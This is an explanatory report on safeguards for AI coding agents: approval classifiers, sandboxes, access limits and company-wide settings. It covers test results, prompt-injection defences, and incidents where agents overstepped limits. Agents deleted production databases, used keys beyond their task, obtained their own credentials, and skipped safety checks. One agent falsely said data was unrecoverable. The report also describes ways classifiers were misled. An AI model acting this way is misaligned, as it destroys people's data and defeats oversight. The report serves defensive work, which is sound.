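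Expiry limits how long a stolen key stays useful. If the secrets in Apiiro's count had been one-hour tokens, almost all would have expired by the time Apiiro searched. An attacker who found one within the hour could still have used it, and expiry doesn't prevent a delete command that takes a second.

A **check on each request** helps when the agent needs a powerful key for a narrow purpose. For example, deploying a fix requires permission to change production, so even a key limited to that task could do damage. A proxy could let the agent deploy only versions that a colleague has approved, and refuse every other change.

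Somebody has to write these limits and update them as the work changes. Gold doubts that companies can yet control access finely enough without constantly getting in the way, and he may be right about unplanned tasks such as fixing an outage. A fixed rule can check that a push goes to the branch the session may use, but it can't easily determine whether a particular database query makes sense for the problem the agent is trying to solve.

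## A second model approves or blocks actions (from March 2026)

A language model can try to judge whether an action fits the task, which a fixed rule cannot do. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code, which uses an approval classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a human approver. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Team customers got it first, as a research preview, and Enterprise and API customers were to follow within days.

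OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April. Both companies wanted to offer something safer to developers who had stopped using approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

### Which actions the classifier reviews

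Claude Code still applies permission rules first. Most read-only actions and edits to files in the project then go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that a developer can check and undo those edits through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits outside the project.

While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores broad allow rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one allowing the project's test command, still apply.

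The classifier decides in up to two steps. The first is a fast check that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the check flags the action, the model gets the same information again with instructions to reason before answering, and the second answer is final. Most actions need only the fast check, which keeps cost and delay down.

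In the failing-test example, Claude Code reads and edits the source files without review. The classifier reviews the command that runs the tests, unless a narrow rule already allows it, and should approve it. If a test then fails with a login error and the agent starts searching configuration files for other tokens, the classifier should block the search because the developer never authorised their use.

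Companies can configure which systems the classifier trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. By default it trusts only the current project and the repositories already connected to that project. At launch it had more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, deploying to production and turning off logging.

The list had grown much longer by November, but one rule had become looser. In March, the classifier blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier now allows them by default but still checks their contents. A company that deploys from `main` therefore can't count on auto mode to stop an unreviewed change, and needs branch protection on GitHub or its own permission rule.

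### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's commentary because the agent could use it to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

Claude Code also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the classifier's input because an attacker could hide instructions in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to an outside address for "validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send secrets to an address the user never mentioned.

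When Anthropic added the commentary and tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The classifier often can't check facts. If the agent cancels job number 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it, or whose job it is. Anthropic accepted this drawback in return for better protection against prompt injection.

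A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. To succeed, hidden instructions must therefore avoid detection by the scanner, cause the agent to follow them, and lead to an action that looks legitimate to a classifier that is not shown them.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and is told to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the developer. Developers and administrators cannot change these limits. If the classifier does not give a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

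When an unattended run reaches the limit, Claude Code has nobody to ask. At launch, it ended the run. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so an agent that keeps trying variations of a blocked action gets more attempts than it did in March.

Developers can lift some blocks by telling Claude that a specific action is allowed. Permission to "force-push", which overwrites a branch's history, must name the branch. Developers can also forbid actions by saying, for example, "don't push", which the classifier treats as a reason to block. That instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

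### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent, instead of a person, reviews Codex's requests to go beyond the sandbox, but not actions the sandbox already allows. Claude Code's classifier works whether or not the sandbox is on. When the sandbox is off, which is the default, any command the classifier wrongly allows runs with the developer's full access.

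| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and outside tools that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, tool calls, tool outputs and the agent's visible updates |
| Can it look things up? | No, but Claude Code tells it about unsaved work before some destructive commands | Yes, with read-only checks |
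| When a person steps in | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, when Codex stops the turn |

The reviewer in Codex receives tool outputs but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check who owns a job the agent is about to cancel, but malicious text in the outputs can also reach it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, someone would have been interrupted for all 720.

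In synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when it includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, although the researchers often agreed that the missed ones weren't serious. They don't give the number of test cases. They also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

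### The March results, and what they mean for a company

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions before the launch.

- Of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5%.
- It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.
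- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

The 17% figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the least certain of the three. It represents about nine of 52 actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without meaning that the agent may overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made the results worse overall.

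To apply these rates, suppose a company has 200 developers whose agents make a million tool calls a month, of which 100 are dangerous overeager actions and 20 are attempts to leak data. These numbers are invented, and a real company's could be very different.

| Assumed monthly volume | Anthropic's March rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000,000 harmless calls | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 4,000 wrong blocks, or 20 per developer |
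| 100 overeager actions | 17% missed | 17 go ahead |
| 20 attempted leaks | 5.7% missed | About 1 goes ahead |

Developers could probably tolerate one wrong block per working day, since the agent usually finds another way to proceed. But there would be about 40 wrong blocks for every correct one, so investigating each block would be a poor use of the security team's time. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but that can't be judged without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

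The 17 overeager actions matter more, especially if the agents can reach production. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a big improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### Do people do better?

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers and published evidence that it was at least as safe as permission prompts are in practice.

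The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

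Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own code and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. An engineer working on the company's live database might refuse far more often, though the gap is so large that a fairer test would probably still find one. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence about ambiguous ones.

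Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

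This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode was no safer. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded.

### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

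Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

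Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include the attacks Anthropic had seen, so the result on the secret ones is better evidence that the improvement applies to new attacks.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against the versions available on 17 July.

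| Product and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% |
| Claude Code in bypass mode (average across models) | 0.09% |
| Codex with Auto-review (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% |
| Codex with Full Access (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the test mostly shows how well the models themselves resist prompt injection. Anthropic nevertheless presents the result as a success for auto mode. Less than a third as many attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review as against Codex with Full Access. Some of that difference may come from the sandbox, which Full Access removes.

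Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in the vendors' own browser tools. Anthropic says in a footnote that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results were published, which could change the results. The Codex figures are therefore a poor guide to the current product.

### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

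*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much worse result. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches. Each request made the user's goal clear but was deliberately ambiguous about, for example, exactly which items the agent could touch. Of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, 81.0% went ahead.

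Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to files in the project, which auto mode allows without review. For instance, when the usual command for deleting stored files wasn't available, the agent edited the project files that recorded them instead. In a real company, the record of running jobs is less likely to be a file in the project folder, so these unreviewed edits may matter less there. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

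The two tests also used very different actions. Anthropic's 17% came from the 52 selected actions, which somebody had already recognised as a problem, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a result on production traffic. In the ambiguous tasks, even a careful person might not have known where the limit was.

In November, a second team, Yang, Zhou and colleagues, ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, another coding agent (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Of the unauthorised actions that reached the reviewing model, Claude Code missed 13 of 24 (54%), Codex 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code 28 of 35 (80%).

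Of those 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, for example only files in the test environment that belonged to a certain person and project. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%. Wrong blocks fell too. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the extra sentence, none of the three tried anything unauthorised in 384 runs.

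The 81% miss rate is a real weakness, but it applies to vague requests and not to everything an agent does. Anthropic designed its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Its list of actions to block includes deleting remote branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches". Because the requests were unclear, the classifier should by that standard have blocked many of the actions it missed, even though it had not been given a rule against them.

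The November study also shows what Anthropic gives up by hiding tool results. Yang and colleagues had nine models review the actions using the same procedure. When given the rules but no tool results, the models missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. They missed 4% when the results were included. None of those results contained hidden instructions, so the study doesn't measure the danger Anthropic was trying to avoid.

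Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. Even with the rules stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

The easiest improvement for developers is to say whose files, which project and which environment a request covers. They will sometimes forget, and their sentences will be less complete than those in the study, which came from the answer key. A company can put the most important limits in its permission rules or the classifier's settings, so that developers don't have to remember to state them in each request.

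### Willison's objection and Anthropic's answer

Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, on the day auto mode came out, that he was "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI" because they are non-deterministic. A model may allow an action that it would refuse another time, whereas a sandbox can block access to a folder every time. He wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default.

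Yang and colleagues' results support him on this point. They submitted the same 24 unauthorised actions to Claude Code's classifier three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16 of them.

Willison also pointed out that auto mode lets the agent install packages already listed in the project's files, so it wouldn't stop an attack through one of those packages. Such an attack had hit LiteLLM, a widely used package, that same morning.

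Anthropic responds that the classifier should be compared with the person it replaces. At a conference in July, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that for prompt injection and data theft "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". According to Willison's August account of the exchange, Wu also said the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and would soon release its evidence.

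After reading that evidence, Willison agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. He noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop an agent from following a package's ordinary-looking setup instructions and installing a second, malicious package.

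Wu's answer is a good argument for replacing prompts with a classifier, but it doesn't address the case for a sandbox. Neither vendor claims that its reviewer is reliable enough to work alone. OpenAI calls Auto-review "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. A company can use both controls, because they cover different failures. The sandbox can stop a malicious package from reaching an unapproved server, even if the classifier approved the installation. The classifier can block a destructive command that the sandbox would allow, such as one against a system the agent has permission to use.

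### The default for enterprise customers

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to turn it on, but Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too within about a month.

That change has since happened. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise. The new default arrived no later than 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. In an update of 22 October, which came with a wider rollout to most of the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators an email before their default changes.

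Sessions still start in Manual mode if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, or if auto mode doesn't support the model. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode in current versions, and Claude Code denies any action that would need approval unless a rule or another control allows it. Developers who had already chosen a different default keep it.

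An Enterprise company that never chose a default may therefore have switched from human approval to a classifier through a routine software update. Administrators can set Manual mode as the default for everyone, or turn auto mode off with the `disableAutoMode` setting. Turning it off may lead some developers to return to the broad allow rules that auto mode would have ignored.

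## Production data lost, and access narrowed (2025 to 2026)

An approval classifier that misses one dangerous command in ten does little harm if the agent cannot change live data. In several incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, agents that could change live data deleted it or took down a service, with no attacker involved.

### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses, on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs apps from plain-language requests. After nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

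The freeze was only an instruction. At the time, Replit apps used one database for testing and live data, so the agent had write access to the live records. According to SaaStr, it ran the destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. It then claimed that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it.

Replit's chief executive said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced. The company began giving each app separate development and production databases. Replit says in its current documentation that the agent can't modify the production database. The agent can usually still read live data through a read replica, a continuously updated, read-only copy.

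The agent can still affect live data in one indirect way. When a developer publishes a new version of the app, Replit updates the structure of the live database to include the changes the agent made to the development database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. But a developer who approves in a hurry can still lose data. For example, if a column has been renamed and the developer doesn't confirm the new name, Replit deletes the old column's contents.

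### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

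Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption and calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Its rebuttal doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment or how engineers restored the service.

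The two explanations are compatible, since Kiro may have chosen a bad fix and the role's permissions may have allowed it. Amazon responded by restricting access, and now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets into production.

### PocketOS and the key for custom domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

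The agent deleted the volume with a Railway key not meant for the staging task. Crane writes that the agent found the key in an unrelated file, and that PocketOS had created it only to add and remove custom web domains. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found the key on the user's machine. The key had account-wide access, the broadest Railway offers, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that its permissions were so broad.

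Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer key. Crane says every Railway key had full power. Abdelwahab says the company already offered keys limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A key limited to staging would have prevented the loss. But managing domains for a live service presumably requires a production key, and Abdelwahab lists no ordinary key that can manage domains but not delete storage, so Crane's complaint is at least partly fair.

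Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older API that deleted the volume immediately. The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them with the volume. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails while renters arrived to collect their cars.

The data was restored by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane were in contact. Railway says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that it also keeps disaster backups at another site. It has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

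PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions but, like Lemkin's freeze, they didn't prevent the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though such admissions are weak evidence.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

On 28 July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database, with permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. Within about ten minutes, all 22 tables were empty, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The lost data included user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

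The agent was using Prisma, a program for managing databases. To work out a change to a database, older versions of Prisma rebuilt its structure in a disposable "shadow" database, which they erased at the start of each run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address in place of the shadow database's, so Prisma erased the live database. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer it was to blame. Backups covered only part of the data, but the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the site, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

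Prisma's Will Madden (2026) responded two days later in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. The new version, Prisma 8, needs no shadow database, so nobody can enter the wrong address for one. Madden argues that warnings work badly on agents. When a warning stops an unattended command, the error message often names the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option.

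Madden is promoting a product, but removing the step prevents this mistake. As Madden acknowledges, it can't protect a database from an agent that has the password and connects without Prisma.

### What Cyera's 188 cases can show

These incidents became known because somebody published them. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) attempted a broader survey for the data security company Cyera in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases of harm relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

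The collection is good evidence that such losses go well beyond a few famous cases. Its largest group is 65 deletions of data, code or cloud systems, mostly by coding agents, which indicates what kind of damage to expect.

The exact totals are less reliable. Halamish and Tokarev divide their incidents into categories of 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218, but they don't explain how this relates to the 188. The categories also include robotaxis that stranded passengers and trading agents that lost money. A month after Crane and Railway announced that the PocketOS data had been recovered, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some of it was permanently lost.

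Incident counts depend heavily on how researchers classify the reports. Of the 290 reports of agents damaging files discussed earlier, the researchers' *Study breakdown* lists only 158 as confirmed incidents.

These reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, but it doesn't know how many agents were running or how much work they did. For example, if reports had grown fivefold while use grew tenfold, the risk per task would have halved. Many companies also keep such incidents quiet, as Halamish and Tokarev point out, while a dramatic deletion can reach millions of people on social media. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells Agent Guardian, which *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) promotes.

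### Controls that would have broken the chain

In the Replit and July 2026 cases, the agent worked directly on live data, so a separate test database would have contained the mistake. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could reach a key that also worked in production. The keys for test and production therefore have to be separate too. The simplest way is to keep test and production in different cloud accounts, with no production key on the machine where the agent works.

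In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code set up a new website in the same cloud environment as an online course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised keeping them apart. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Claude Code was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a record of those it manages. The agent was supposed to remove some duplicates, but it had loaded an older record that listed the whole course platform. Terraform deleted everything in that record, including two and a half years of students' work.

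Terraform can produce a plan that lists what it will create, change or delete before it acts, and a person reading that plan might have spotted the course database and prevented this. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. In the July 2026 case, a plan would have come too late, because Prisma erased the database while working out the changes.

A read-only role is a login that lets its user view data in a database or cloud service but not change it. If the agents on Replit and in the July 2026 case had used one, their destructive commands would have returned only an error. But read-only access doesn't keep data confidential, because an agent that can query customer records can still send them to its model provider or copy them into a log.

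Some work does need changes to live systems. With temporary elevation, the agent normally has a read-only role, and a person grants it a stronger one for a specific job and a short time. During an outage, for example, an engineer might let the agent restart one service for the next 30 minutes. The agent can still make a mistake in that time, so the temporary role should cover only that service and exclude deletion. A stronger key left in a file from an earlier job, as at PocketOS, would let the agent bypass these limits.

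Deletion protection blocks the deletion of a database until somebody turns the protection off. Grigorev turned it on after the incident, but notes that a command can turn it off, so it protects best when the agent's key can't change the setting. A delay such as Railway's 48 hours allows the deletion request but leaves time to cancel it. Neither measure would have prevented the website's data loss in July 2026, because Prisma emptied the tables without deleting the database.

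Backups are the last resort, and they help only if a key that can delete the data can't also be used to delete the backups. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. PocketOS also depended on its provider for recovery, which a company shouldn't count on.

The safest backup is in a separate account, under a key that the agent never uses. A separate storage area may not be enough. In Railway's *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a forum user warns that if someone deletes a project, any backup stored inside it is deleted too. Grigorev now also runs a program that restores a copy of the database every night and queries it, so he learns of a broken backup before he needs it.

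Not every team needs all of these controls. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev judged separate cloud accounts and approval pipelines excessive for a one-person project, and instead chose separate Terraform projects, deletion protection and independent backups. A company that holds customers' data has less reason to go without separate accounts and approval pipelines.

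### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates faults in services running on the company's cloud and can carry out some repairs. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft describe how the team redesigned the agent after four incidents of its own, none of which involved an attacker.

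| What the agent did | What made it possible | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained new GitHub credentials for itself when its token expired | It could read the source code of its own harness | Run the harness and the agent's commands in separate environments, and keep real credentials out of the agent's |
| Sent a test screenshot to a public text-recognition service | Its commands could reach the internet | Block all destinations that nobody has approved |
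| Found a customer's credential, quoted it and saved it to memory | Tool output went straight to the model | Remove secrets from the output first (in internal trials) |
| Shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five safety checks | The approval policy didn't cover the route it used | Require approval for every change, and develop a risk check |

Mehta and Agarwal conclude that "the environment is the policy". An instruction in the prompt influences what the agent tries to do, and the agent may be able to alter or avoid a check that runs beside it. They therefore put the controls out of the agent's reach, in the runtime, which is the software and infrastructure that carry out the agent's actions.

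Suppose the agent is investigating a slow website. Its reasoning takes place in a trusted part of the system, and its commands run in a separate microVM. When a command needs to log in somewhere, a credential proxy replaces a placeholder with a real credential for that one request. The agent can read logs and settings without asking, but it needs a person's approval to restart the website. The runtime blocks any attempt to delete something.

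If a company had applied all these controls to PocketOS's task, the blocked network could have stopped the agent from contacting Railway. The proxy would have refused a request unrelated to the task, and the rule against deletion would still have applied if both had failed.

The rule for changes applies regardless of risk, so restarting a spare test machine needs the same approval as restarting a system that customers depend on. Mehta and Agarwal are building a separate guard that checks the operation, its target and the evidence for the operation. The guard might allow a restart when current data confirms that a test machine has stopped responding, but refer the action to a person when a check is missing.

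They call this the least settled part of the design. It resembles an approval classifier, but the guard would probably have to read logs to judge the evidence, which would expose it to the kind of planted text that Anthropic keeps from its own classifier.

Microsoft also reports gaps that it has since closed. In one, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an MCP server could expand what it offered after the company had approved it, and nothing detected the change. A security team testing such a system should try to reach the same result by every available route, not just check that one command fails.

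The article describes a network that blocks everything by default, but Microsoft's documentation lists "Unrestricted" as the default network mode for customers' agents. The documentation recommends that mode only for short-lived tests without sensitive data, so customers also need to check their own settings. Microsoft gives no figures for how many harmful actions the new design has stopped or how often engineers have to approve a change.

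### Should agents have production access at all?

SaaStr concluded from its loss that agents should have direct production access only with explicit, temporary permission and full records. The argument for keeping them out altogether is that a deletion can be permanent, instructions didn't prevent the ones at Replit and PocketOS, and in the PocketOS and Grigorev cases the ordinary backups were unavailable when the owners needed them.

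The main evidence for giving agents broad access is Anthropic's report that its developers are more productive now that Claude routinely has enough access to take down an internal service. Anthropic gives no measurement of the gain or count of the failures, so outsiders can't judge whether the gain outweighs the harm. The example is also limited to internal services, where an outage might mainly disrupt Anthropic's own staff, whereas the PocketOS deletion left rental companies without bookings.

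Anthropic writes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access "far more broadly" than one that writes to production. Microsoft similarly advises customers to give Azure SRE Agent read-only roles for investigation and limited write access only for approved repairs.

Agents without production access can still contribute to outages, because people act on their advice. In a statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool, which had relied on an outdated internal wiki.

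A complete ban therefore seems stricter than the evidence requires for most companies. Reading logs and settings is a large part of debugging, and an agent can do it without being able to destroy anything. Write access is easier to justify for changes that someone reviews and that the team has practised reversing. Permission to delete live databases or their backups is much harder to defend. On Replit, at PocketOS, in Grigorev's cloud account and on the website in July 2026, the agent's task didn't require deleting a live database, so withholding that permission would have hindered the developers very little.

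## Central settings and logs for a whole company (from spring 2026)

If each developer has to turn on the sandbox and keep the permission prompts, some laptops will have neither. For example, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which skips the prompts. An administrator can apply the same limits to everyone in the company through managed settings, which individual developers can't override.

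In April 2026, Anthropic was still testing a way to deliver company-wide settings from its servers, according to *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the settings and logs it uses for Codex on its staff's machines.

### Requirements and defaults in Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements from managed defaults. Requirements limit the values a setting can have, and developers can't override them. A managed default sets the value Codex starts with. Developers can change that value during a session, but Codex restores the default at the next launch.

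Suppose a company requires Codex to run in `read-only` or `workspace-write` mode and makes `read-only` the default. A developer can switch to `workspace-write` to edit a project. If the developer's own configuration file sets the mode to `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox's limits, Codex uses a permitted mode instead and notifies the developer. A security team should therefore put every limit it relies on in the requirements.

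Requirements can reach a machine in three ways. Codex can download them from OpenAI when a developer signs in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account. On a Mac, they can come through device management (MDM) software, which IT departments use to configure laptops remotely. An administrator can also put them in a file in a system folder. The download takes priority over device management, which takes priority over the file, but a lower-priority source can fill in settings that the higher ones leave out.

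Administrators can also write different requirements for different groups of staff, but these don't combine. If one group's policy limits the sandbox and another's limits approvals, a developer in both groups gets only the first matching policy.

OpenAI describes the download of a company's requirements as best-effort. Codex uses a saved copy while it is valid and otherwise tries to fetch a new one. If that fails, Codex runs without the downloaded requirements. This keeps developers working during an outage, but a company that can't accept Codex running without them should also install its requirements on each machine. It should test what its version of Codex does when the download fails, since this can change between releases.

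### Managed settings in Claude Code

In Claude Code, managed settings take precedence over command-line options and over user and project settings files. They can come from Anthropic's servers, device management or a file on the machine. On Windows, they can also come from a location that developers can edit themselves, so Anthropic advises against relying on it for enforcement.

If a managed setting turns off bypass mode, a developer can't turn it back on. But developers can still add their own entries to the company's lists, as they can with permission rules, unless the administrator sets a separate lock. If the administrator locks the list of network destinations, Claude Code blocks every host outside the company's list without asking the developer.

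The table shows the settings that matter most for limiting an agent. Everything in the Codex column is a requirement except the login settings, which are ordinary configuration settings.

| What it controls | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | `allowed_sandbox_modes` | `sandbox.enabled`, with `failIfUnavailable` to stop Claude Code if the sandbox can't start |
| Network destinations | `allowed_domains`, with `managed_allowed_domains_only` as the lock | `allowedDomains`, with `allowManagedDomainsOnly` as the lock |
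| MCP servers | `mcp_servers` | `allowedMcpServers`, with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` as the lock |
| Login | `forced_login_method` and `forced_chatgpt_workspace_id` | `forceLoginMethod` and `forceLoginOrgUUID` |
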